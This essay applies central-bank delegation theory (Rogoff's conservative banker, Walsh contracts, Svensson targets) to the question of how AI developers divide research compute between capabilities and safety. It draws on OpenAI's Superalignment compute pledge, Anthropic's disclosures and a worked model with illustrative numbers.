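# Delegating the split of AI research compute between capabilities and safety to an independent authority

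## Promises to move research compute to safety

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how much of their computing power goes to making those systems more capable and how much to making them safe. Management usually makes this decision, but it could instead delegate it in advance to another body, in a way that management cannot easily reverse. Economists have studied such delegation in monetary policy, where Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who puts more weight on low inflation than society does. The counterpart at an AI developer would be a safety-weighted authority, a body that decides how much computing power safety research receives and gives safety more weight than management does.

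The case for an independent authority rests on doubt that leading developers will keep their promise to put their AI systems to work on safety as those systems grow more powerful. They will have to keep it when the systems have become dangerous. By then the systems will also be very good at building their own successors, and developers will have more to gain than ever from using them that way.

### Research compute and AI labor

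Research compute is the computing power that a developer uses for research rather than for serving customers. It covers the final training run of a new model, the many experiments that come before it and, increasingly, AI systems that work as researchers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

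Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, it estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Another $2.7 billion went to running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion or so covered salaries and all other costs, so on these figures Anthropic spent more on research compute than on staff.

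A developer that wanted more safety research used to rely mainly on hiring, which is slow. Few people have the skills, a new team needs months to become useful, and an engineer who makes chips run faster can't quickly become a specialist in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AI labor removes most of these obstacles. The researchers are copies of a model, their number depends on how much compute they get, and a manager can move ten thousand of them to another project by changing instructions and quotas. A developer can then shift research effort by changing the safety share, the fraction of research compute spent on making AI systems safe, rather than by changing hiring plans and team budgets. It can raise the share within a week and lower it again the week after.

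AIs that do research need compute both to run and to carry out experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that once AI does the research, a leading developer would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. A safety team with plenty of AI labor but no compute for experiments would be unable to test its ideas experimentally.

### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls the decisive period "crunch time". She and Rob Wiblin both used the term when he interviewed her on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in an episode released in February 2026 that Wiblin says they recorded in October 2025. In her usage, crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of AI research at the leading company. Progress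 that would otherwise have taken ten or twenty years might then take one or two, or even six months. More loosely, the term means the period when AI systems do much of AI research and capabilities are close to dangerous levels.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that society should then redirect as much AI labor as it can from further AI research to protective work: alignment, defenses against cyberattacks and new pathogens, and tools for making better collective decisions. She thinks of this as a dial. By default almost 100% of AI labor goes into making better AI, a full pause would bring that to zero, and any setting in between is possible. The plan requires AI systems to become useful for safety work months before they become uncontrollable. If that interval lasts only days, or if the systems turn out to be brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, the division of compute will matter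 little.

Cotra sees some version of this plan in the published safety strategies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When she discussed with Wiblin how it would most likely fail, her first answer was that the companies would not carry out the redirection. She also thought it possible that alignment would be too hard, which was the answer he had expected. The companies had not said what fraction of their AI labor they would move, and they would be under great pressure from competitors at the time. She suggested that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put 100 of them, or 0.1%, on safety, though even that may be more than its human safety staff ever numbered. She would rather see companies raise the share gradually as their systems improve, because large corporations are bad at changing course suddenly.

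It is hard for outsiders to judge how close the industry is to crunch time. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. One of the more detailed releases, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026), gave figures for AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and compute allocation.

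Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company rated its work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below it, where AI does large chunks under close direction. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic does not claim full autonomy for any of the work it measured.

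The 26% figure is uncertain. Developers share no standard method for such ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI's work among the acknowledged difficulties. It is also unclear how much faster research goes when Claude leads a quarter of the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. By Cotra's test, crunch time has not begun there, although the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in only six months.

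Anthropic's post also included a rarer disclosure, an estimate of the company's own safety share. Soni reports for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that in a sample week in July about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. This is close to the disclosure Cotra had asked for the previous autumn. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted compute as capabilities work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. It also cautions, as Raj notes, that safety research can take a lot of time without taking much compute. Both points are fair, but the reported share depends heavily on the counting rule, and a company that counted all mixed work as safety could report a much larger share for the same activity. A single week also cannot reveal a trend. *Measuring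 AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not capture whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes metrics to find out.

### Why a developer might break the promise

Time inconsistency occurs when a plan is best at the time it is made, but its maker no longer prefers it when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a teacher announces a Friday test so that the class will study. By Friday the class has studied and marking the papers would take an evening, so the teacher would rather cancel, even though nothing unexpected has happened and the teacher's goals haven't changed. But students who know the teacher well will expect the cancellation and won't study.

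A promise about compute can fail in this way because the developer gets much of the benefit of promising at the start. Researchers who care about safety accept its job offers, the press and the public extend some goodwill, and legislators may settle for lighter rules. By crunch time, the developer already has most of these benefits but still has to give up the compute it promised.

Capabilities work may also have become more valuable since the developer made its promise. If AI systems can speed up AI research, each unit of compute spent on that research produces more than it did then, and a developer that holds back may lose its lead to one that does not. Giving in to this temptation is time inconsistency if the developer foresaw it and promised anyway. But if the developer has learned something new, such as that its systems are much safer than it feared, changing the plan may be right, and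 the people who made the promise might agree. An arrangement that keeps the developer from giving in to temptation should still let it respond to new information.

A company may also break a promise to move compute to safety because different people are now in charge. Chief executives leave, boards turn over, investors gain influence, and the new decision-makers may never have wanted the old plan. This is not strictly time inconsistency, since nobody has changed their mind, but it looks the same from outside.

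These explanations should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. A fixed penalty for breaking the promise might be enough if the only problem is that the developer has already received the benefits of making it. If capabilities work keeps gaining in value, the penalty has to grow too, or breaking the promise will eventually be worth the penalty. If the leadership changes, the new leaders could waive any penalty they control, so someone they cannot replace has to control it.

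### OpenAI's 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new safety effort. A team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, was to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its efforts.

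The announcement was also a job advertisement, appealing for researchers and engineers near the top and again at the end. Some readers thought it promised more than it did. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

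The phrase "secured to date" weakens the pledge because it ties it to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and developers' compute grows fast. If capacity tripled every year, for example, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and 20% of the 2023 capacity would be about 0.7% of the total. If capacity only doubled each year, the figure would be 2.5%. Tripling is plausible, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though spending is not the same as capacity.

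The phrase "over the next four years" adds a second ambiguity. The table continues the illustration, with capacity of 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in the four years, for a total of 40.

| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's actual capacity | 8 | 20% |
| 20% of 2023 capacity in every year | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of 2023 capacity in every year, adding up to 20% | 0.2 | 0.5% |

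The most generous reading of OpenAI's 20% promise gives forty times as much compute as the least generous, and the team that was promised the compute did not know which reading was meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, *Fortune*, May 21, 2024) reports that, according to one source, there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown a breach before the final year, which ends in July 2027.

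About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, speaking anonymously, all told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however the promise was interpreted. Its allocation came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which leadership reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but higher-ups routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s requests for comment. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its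 more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25, ten months after the announcement, and reassigned its remaining members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, publicly thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. The approach they described favored testing models under development over theoretical work on how to make future, more powerful ones safe. Formally, the pledge could continue without the team, because OpenAI had dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute.

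Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman, the staff revolted and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with the standing to win arguments over its allocation. This suggests that the cause was a change in who held power. One source disagreed and said that the trouble had existed from the start, under the same leaders who had made the pledge. If that source is right, turnover cannot fully explain the trouble, and the likelier causes are that OpenAI had already gained what it could from the pledge or that its other projects had become more pressing. Leike's complaint that safety had come second to "shiny products" suggests the latter. The evidence is one-sided because OpenAI gave no account of its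 own, but the sources' agreement that the team had trouble getting compute is hard to dismiss.

### Who could have enforced it

OpenAI's announcement set no unit for measuring the compute and no reporting dates, and it named nobody outside the company to check the allocation. The team's members were best placed to notice a shortfall, but they could only ask again or resign. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI claw back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing its paperwork. The public learned of the missing compute from anonymous sources after the team had been dissolved.

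A law or a contract could in principle work better than a promise. Wiblin suggested that developers might agree among themselves to spend, say, half their compute on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra expected such a contract to run into antitrust law. If a law set the share instead, someone would have to decide what counts as safety research and go from team to team asking what each was working on. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this would take regulators with deep technical knowledge, who mostly do not exist yet.

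AI companies have since weakened related pledges. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, and that some had made the pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Promises to pause differ from promises about compute, but both are easy to make and hard to keep, and these four companies loosened theirs as their systems became more capable. The institute also found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. At Google DeepMind,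 it found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Whether a body can hold a developer to its word depends on what it decides, what it can see, who appoints, funds and removes its members, and who can overrule it. The Superalignment team could propose research but did not set its own compute budget. It knew that its requests were refused but never learned how the company counted the 20%. Executives who were also responsible for OpenAI's other research controlled the team's budget and could overrule it, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of creating it.

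## Why a central banker who weighs inflation more heavily can help

A government's promise to hold inflation low is also easy to make and hard to keep. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They argued that a government that shares the public's goals, understands the economy perfectly and chooses the best policy at every moment can still end up with a worse result than one that follows a fixed rule.

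Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on how fast they expect prices to rise. If inflation then turns out higher than they expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and produce more. A government that thinks employment is too low will want this extra inflation. But firms and workers know that when they bargain, so they expect the extra inflation and write it into wages. The government then has to deliver that much inflation just to keep employment where it was. Economists call this extra inflation, which brings no gain in employment, the inflation bias.

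Kydland and Prescott compared this with building on a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it will build no dams. People build houses anyway, because they know that once the houses exist the government will find it best to protect them, and army engineers then build levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Few people would therefore want a government to decide on patent protection only after seeing the invention. Kydland and Prescott thought it equally absurd to choose inflation that way, though this was standard advice at the time. The problem arises even though their policymaker takes the whole future into account. When he chooses, wages already reflect what people expected him to do, so he has no reason to consider how those expectations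 affected wages.

Even a well-meaning policymaker can be tempted to create surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983) point out in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so employment settles below the level best for society. Surprise inflation that raises employment therefore benefits the public too. It also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation cut that value by about $10 billion, which the government would otherwise have had to raise in taxes.

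### The Barro-Gordon model

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed Kydland and Prescott's example into a model with an explicit cost for each outcome. The version here adds a shock that the policymaker sees before acting, which Rogoff's argument needs. Output relative to its normal level is

y = p − pᵉ + u

where p is inflation, pᵉ is the inflation that firms and workers expected when they set wages, and u is a supply shock. A jump in the price of oil makes u negative and a good harvest makes it positive. The shock averages zero and has variance v. Firms and workers have to set wages before they know u, while the policymaker chooses p afterwards.

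Society's loss is

x·p² + (y − k)²

where k is the amount by which the government wants output to exceed its normal level, and x is the weight society puts on inflation relative to output. Squaring means that one large miss hurts more than several small ones.

Suppose x = k = 1, with no shock for now. If people expect no inflation, the government does best by choosing p = 0.5. Output rises by 0.5 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.5. But people who can work this out will expect 0.5, and the government's best choice is then 0.75. If they expect 0.75, it is 0.875. Expected and actual inflation keep rising until both reach 1, where a little more inflation would hurt as much as the extra output would help. Output is then back at its normal level and the loss is 2, twice what it would have been if people had expected zero inflation and got it.

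Now let the government hand the choice of p to a delegate who puts weight w on inflation in place of x. She minimizes w·p² + (p − pᵉ + u − k)², and because firms and workers have already set wages, she takes pᵉ as given. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p = (pᵉ + k − u)/(1 + w)

Firms and workers know that she will behave in this way, but they do not know u. They put in its average, zero, and expect pᵉ = (pᵉ + k)/(1 + w), which simplifies to pᵉ = k/w. Substituting this into her choice gives

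p = k/w − u/(1 + w)

The inflation bias, k/w, grows with the government's ambition for output and shrinks as the delegate cares more about inflation. It doesn't raise output, because everyone expects the extra inflation.

The term −u/(1 + w) is her response to the shock. When u is negative, she allows more inflation, which reduces the fall in output from u to w·u/(1 + w). This inflation is useful because nobody could have built it into wages beforehand. A larger w reduces both this useful inflation and the wasteful kind.

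A binding rule could in principle remove the inflation bias and still let monetary policy respond to shocks. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in 1986, Rogoff doubted that anyone could write such a rule. Lawmakers in 1960, for example, would have had little idea how monetary policy should respond to an oil shock. If lawmakers add a vague emergency clause, a government will be tempted to abuse it, and if they spell out every contingency, hardly anyone outside the government will be able to check whether it complied.

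A government might also keep its word to protect its reputation. In the 1983 model of Barro and Gordon, a government that springs a surprise faces high expected inflation in the next period, and then people trust it again. This threat cannot sustain zero inflation, because the gain from a surprise comes today and an equal loss comes later, when it counts for less. If a unit of loss next period counts as q units today, the lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the full bias, or about 5% of the bias when q is 0.9 and a third when q is 0.5. Rogoff thought reputation too fragile to rely on, since models of this kind have many possible outcomes, including one in which the public never trusts the government.

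### The best weight on inflation

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a remedy that leaves the decision to someone's judgment. Society appoints a conservative central banker, meaning one who puts more weight on low inflation than society does. To find out how much more, one has to judge her choices by society's weight x rather than by her own. Her policy gives society an expected loss of

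k² + x·k²/w² + v·(x + w²)/(1 + w)²

Society bears the k² whatever she does, because average output never rises above normal. The middle term is the cost of the inflation bias. The last term is the cost of shocks, which disturb both inflation and output. With x = k = v = 1, the rounded figures are:

| Who or what sets inflation | Average inflation | Loss from the bias | Loss from shocks | Total, including k² = 1 |
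|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate who shares society's weight (w = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Delegate with the best weight (w ≈ 3.24) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| Delegate who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Ideal binding rule | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In this example, the best conservative banker closes about three quarters of the gap between the worst of these outcomes and the ideal rule, but she stabilizes output less when shocks hit. If u = −1, a delegate who shares society's weight lets inflation rise to 1.5 and output fall by 0.5, while the conservative banker lets inflation rise to only about 0.55 and output fall by 0.76.

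Rogoff's central result is that the best weight is above society's own but finite. The loss is lowest where

x·k²/w³ = v·(w − x)/(1 + w)³

The left side is the gain from a slightly smaller bias, and the right side is the harm from a slightly worse response to shocks (after dividing both by two). When w = x, the right side is zero, because a delegate with society's weight already handles shocks as society would wish. A small increase in w then does almost no harm but still reduces the bias, so the best weight must be above x. As w becomes very large, the gain shrinks faster than the harm, so beyond some point extra weight does more harm than good. The two sides are equal at only one value of w. In the example, the condition becomes (1 + w)³ = w³·(w − 1), which gives w ≈ 3.24.

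The best weight depends heavily on the government's ambition k and the variance of shocks. If k doubles to 2, the best weight rises to about 7. If instead the variance rises to 4, it falls to about 1.9. With no shocks, there would be no limit to how conservative the banker should be, and with k = 0 there would be no reason to appoint anyone who differs from society. A banker who cares only about inflation can also do worse than one who shares society's weight. With x = k = 1, this happens whenever v exceeds 2. Rogoff gave the example of a country that has to prepare for war and needs to inflate away part of its debt. A banker who cared only about inflation would refuse, which might do great harm.

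He also described how Congress sincerely complains that a well-chosen banker keeps interest rates too high, because wages are already fixed and more inflation would now raise employment. Yet Congress reappoints him, since people would expect more inflation under a successor less concerned about it. Congress would complain about even the best possible banker, so its complaints are not evidence that it chose badly.

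Rogoff's argument assumes that the government cannot immediately take the decision back, but the delegation need not be permanent. Surprise inflation raises employment only until people can adjust their wages, so a central bank whose charter the legislature can revoke is still useful if revoking it takes time, as it does when a bill must go through committee hearings and debate. Whether governments are held back in this way has to be checked against the history of actual central banks.

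The public also has to believe that the banker is conservative. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that nobody can be certain of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that it is enough to sort candidates into groups that are more or less likely to be tough on inflation, and that a candidate's career, friends and past statements give some indication. This seems right, although a candidate who wants the job has a reason to sound tough.

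Economists still disagree about how large the problem is. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, suggest that central banks and the public may have learned that pushing output too high ends in inflation. If so, k in the model would now be close to zero, and Rogoff's banker would have little left to correct. But in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and colleagues study a central bank that cannot bind itself, using a more modern model in which firms set their own prices and change them only occasionally. They find a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

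### Contracts, targets and overrides

The conservative banker lowers inflation at the price of a worse response to shocks. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that in the basic model society need not pay that price. His government appoints a banker who shares its weight x and gives her a contract that charges her for inflation. If the charge is t for each unit, she minimizes x·p² + (y − k)² + t·p, and the same steps as before lead to

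p = (k − t/2)/x − u/(1 + x)

With t = 2k, the bias disappears and the banker responds to shocks as society wants. The loss in the example is then 1.5, the same as under an ideal rule. The contract works because the charge is the same for every unit of inflation. A banker who takes expectations as given ignores part of the harm from inflation, and a constant charge makes up for that part without making her more reluctant to respond to shocks.

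The charge need not be money. Persson and Tabellini suggest it could be a lower chance of reappointment, or damage to the banker's reputation when outside evaluators criticize her record. They also found that if interest rates are often at zero, the best contract may reward inflation in normal times instead of penalizing it. When rates are at zero, a central bank cannot cut them to revive demand, so it would like people to expect more inflation, which lowers the real cost of borrowing.

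Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, stresses that his contract, a simple charge on inflation, gives the ideal result only if the banker shares society's view of the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment. If the contract were offered to Rogoff's conservative banker, with weight w, the charge would still remove the bias, but her response to shocks would remain −u/(1 + w), which is too weak. A government that wanted to use both remedies would need a more complicated contract.

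New Zealand came close to writing such a contract into law. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the bank's sole monetary objective. The finance minister and the governor agreed on a public target (inflation of 0–2% at the time) and on events that would justify missing it, such as a natural disaster or a change in indirect taxes. The governor was otherwise free to set policy, but could lose his job if he missed the target. Walsh shows that a threat of dismissal can achieve the same result as the ideal contract in the basic model. A government may privately welcome surprise inflation, but it will still want to fire the banker who produced it, because it wants low inflation in future and can appoint someone new.

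Someone other than the banker should choose the target, or at least have a say in it. Rogoff argues that society gains by appointing a banker more conservative than itself. Walsh notes that, by the same argument, a conservative banker would gain by handing policy to somebody more conservative still. In the example, society with weight 1 picks a banker with weight 3.24, whose own best choice would be a banker with weight 7.9. Walsh found that a banker who can set her own measure of success makes inflation her only goal, however much society cares about unemployment.

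Chortareas and Miller (2000) added the cost of the contract to the government's objective and found that the best contract then removes only part of the bias. The more weight the government gives to that cost, the more of the bias remains.

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reached Walsh's result without any payment. The government again picks a banker with its own weight x, but it tells her to aim for inflation of b rather than zero, so she minimizes x·(p − b)² + (y − k)². Average inflation is then b + k/x. If the government sets b = −k/x, the bias brings average inflation up to zero and the response to shocks stays as society wants it. In the example, the banker aims for −1 and delivers 0. This is Walsh's contract in another form, because x·(p + k/x)² equals x·p² + 2k·p plus a constant.

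Oddly, the banker in this design misses her target on average, as Svensson acknowledged. Firms and workers know she will, so the target is not fully credible. He still thought targets were much easier to put into practice than contracts.

A constant target or a constant charge matches an ideal rule only when one year's unemployment has no effect on the next. If unemployment persists, the temptation to inflate is stronger in some years than in others. Svensson found that the two designs are still equivalent then, but both remove only the average bias. A target that moves with the state of the economy can remove the rest of the bias, but inflation still varies too much. To match the ideal rule, the government in Svensson's model has to give the moving target to a banker who also puts extra weight on inflation, as Rogoff's banker does.

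Whereas contracts and targets change what the banker wants, Susanne Lohmann's 1992 design keeps Rogoff's conservative banker and lets the government overrule her if it accepts a loss for doing so. Suppose the banker has a weight of 3.24 and people expect inflation of 0.31. Once the government has seen the shock, u, it would gain about 0.14·(1.31 − u)² by setting inflation itself, measured in the same units as society's loss. That comes to 0.24 in an ordinary year, 0.74 when u = −1 and 1.53 when u = −2. If the loss from overruling her is 1, the government leaves her alone in ordinary and moderately bad years but would step in after a shock of −2. She can foresee this, so in such a year she allows just enough extra inflation that overruling her isn't worthwhile. The government therefore gets a proper response in an emergency without having to use its power.

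If the penalty for overruling the banker were below 0.24 in this example, the government would want to overrule her even in ordinary years, and most of the benefit of appointing her would be lost. If the penalty were enormous, she would be as unbending in a crisis as Rogoff's banker. Walsh credits the design with improving the tradeoff between the inflation bias and stabilization, but it does not remove the bias. Firms and workers also foresee the extra inflation in very bad years, which raises expected inflation somewhat above the 0.31 used here.

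In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood argue that a banker who differs from society still has a role, though Walsh's and Svensson's results might seem to leave none. In their model, the supply shock is u = s + e, where wage setters know s before they sign contracts and learn e only later. Expected inflation under a delegate with weight w is then (k − s)/w, so the bias changes from year to year. A fixed charge of 2k removes the constant part and leaves −s/w. This remaining inflation is pure waste, because people have already built it into wages and it does nothing for output.

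Putting more weight on inflation reduces this waste. Suppose s and e each account for half the variance in the example. A banker who weighs inflation as society does and faces Walsh's fixed charge then produces a loss of 2.25. A banker with a weight of 3.24 and the same charge produces about 1.87, compared with 1.75 under an ideal rule. A charge that varied with s would achieve the ideal without a conservative banker, but the government would have to measure s and write it into the contract. Herrendorf and Lockwood found that a conservative banker helps when the government cannot tailor its instructions to every circumstance and no choice of target or contract removes the varying part of the bias.

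Persson and Tabellini reach a similar conclusion by studying contracts. They doubt that a contract could refer to the normal level of output, because economists have to estimate it from models that disagree. If wage setters can observe changes in that level but nobody can write them into the contract, the best contract adds a penalty on the square of the gap between inflation and its target. This penalty makes the banker behave as if she cared more about inflation than society does. The penalty should be larger when the temptation to inflate varies a lot, and smaller when the economy often suffers shocks that the banker ought to respond to.

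## The same model applied to an AI developer's compute

In a developer's case, the safety share of compute replaces the interest rate, management replaces the government, and a safety-weighted authority replaces the central bank. Recruits, customers and legislators are like the wage setters, because they have to act on the developer's promise before they can see whether it keeps it. The model is this reference's own illustration and uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, since nobody has measured the real values.

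### Choosing the safety share

At crunch time, whoever makes the decision picks the safety share s, in percent of research compute, that minimizes

x·(s − S)² + (s − c − e + b)²

S is the share that would be best for safety alone, which is 60% in this example. It is below 100% because safety researchers need capable models to study and work with. The share that would be best for capabilities alone is c, which is 20% in this example. It is above zero because a model that ignores instructions is of little use to anyone. The weight on safety relative to capabilities is x, and for management x is 1.

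The surprise e averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 points. It is positive if, for example, a new model is harder to control than expected, so that even capabilities work needs more safety work. The temptation b is zero when the developer makes its plan and 20 points at crunch time.

Setting the derivative to zero, a decision-maker with weight w picks

s = (w·S + c + e − b)/(1 + w)

With w = 1 and b = 0, this gives the original plan, 40 + e/2. At crunch time, management picks 30 + e/2. It still responds to surprises as planned, but it always allocates ten points too little to safety.

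The temptation can arise even if the developer's goals never change. Multiplying out the second term of the loss shows that b adds 2b, or 40, to the loss for each point of safety share. Suppose that the early benefits of a promise, such as easier hiring, reduce the loss by 40 for each point of safety share that people expect. When the developer makes its plan, the two amounts cancel, so the best plan is the one for b = 0. By crunch time the developer has already received the benefits, and only the added loss remains.

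People who foresee this will expect 30% and reward the developer for 30%, just as wage setters write expected inflation into wages. The developer then does worse by its own standards and would gain by handing the decision to someone who will stick to the plan. But this part of the parallel is shaky, because wage setters bargain repeatedly and bear the losses from their mistakes, while a researcher choosing an employer, or a legislator new to the subject, may believe the promise. If people believe its promises, the developer has little reason to give up the decision.

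Suppose the developer appoints a delegate who feels the same temptation but gives safety a weight of 2. She picks a share of 40 + e/3. Her average share matches the plan's, but after a surprise of 10 points she moves the share by only 3.3 points, where the plan calls for 5. A delegate who cares only about safety picks 60% whatever the surprise. The table compares these choices with some alternatives. The error is the average squared gap between the chosen share and the share the original plan calls for after the same surprise.

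| Who or what sets the share | Average share | Response to a surprise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management at crunch time | 30% | e/2 | 100 |
| Tempted delegate with weight 2 | 40% | e/3 | about 3 |
| Delegate who cares only about safety | 60% | none | 425 |
| Fixed rule of 40% | 40% | none | 25 |
| Delegate without the temptation, weight 1 | 40% | e/2 | 0 |
| Delegate without the temptation, weight 2 | about 47% | e/3 | about 47 |

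A delegate who cares only about safety does much worse than management left to itself. The fixed rule does better than management, but only because surprises are small here compared with the temptation. If the standard deviation of the surprises were 20 points, the rule and management would do equally badly.

For a tempted delegate, a weight of 1 + b/20 gets the average right, which is 2 when b is 20. The weight with the smallest error is slightly lower, about 1.96, because a little less weight makes her more responsive to surprises. The developer has to choose her before it knows how strong the temptation will be. If it chooses a delegate with weight 2 and b turns out to be 40, she averages only 33%.

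### Freedom from temptation, weight and independence

A delegate who does not feel the temptation needs no extra weight on safety. With a weight of 1 she reproduces the original plan exactly, and with a weight of 2 she overshoots to about 47%. Similarly, in monetary policy, Rogoff's banker needs extra weight on inflation only because she too wants output above its normal level.

A developer that wants to keep its plan should therefore look first at what its delegates would gain from capabilities work, such as shares, bonuses or a career at the company, and only then at how strongly they feel about safety. Taking away the shares may not be enough, because a delegate who badly wants the company to beat a less careful rival is tempted by capabilities work even if she owns no stock. If she feels half the temptation, she needs a weight of 1.5.

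The overshoot to 47% is an error only relative to the developer's own plan, and the public may want more safety than the developer planned. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest less in safety than is best for the whole market because it is not paid for all of the benefit. A public that gave safety a weight of 3 would want a safety share of 50%, and would prefer the delegate who overshoots to the one who follows the plan.

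An authority may have to share the decision with management. *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1998) models a central bank that shares control of policy with the government. Policy minimizes a weighted average of the bank's loss and society's loss, and the weight on the bank's loss measures its independence. A weight of 1 means the government never interferes, and 0 means the bank has no say. In this model, only the product of the bank's independence and the extra weight it puts on inflation affects policy, so a government can make up for a lack of independence by appointing a banker who puts more weight on inflation.

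Applying their formula to compute gives the weight that an authority needs for the safety share to average 40%:

| Authority's say in the decision | Weight needed if it feels the temptation | Weight needed if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 1 |
| Half | 3 | 2 |
| A quarter | 5 | 4 |

An authority without the temptation and with a weight of 2 overshoots when it decides alone, but gets the average exactly right if management keeps half the say. As the authority's say shrinks toward zero, the weight it needs to do this grows without limit.

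Eijffinger and Hoeberichts also estimated how much extra conservatism twelve European countries needed. Germany, whose central bank was the most independent, needed the least, and Sweden needed the most. This does not confirm the theory, because the calculation assumes that conservatism and legal independence can replace each other. It counts the conservatism a country needed as whatever its legal independence did not already cover.

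Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (2008), in *The trade-off between central bank independence and conservatism*, found the same tradeoff in a more modern model. They warned politicians that attempts to weaken the European Central Bank would only make it more conservative. An authority inside a company may be unable to respond that way. If management helps choose the authority's members, it can appoint less conservative people at the same time as it weakens the authority.

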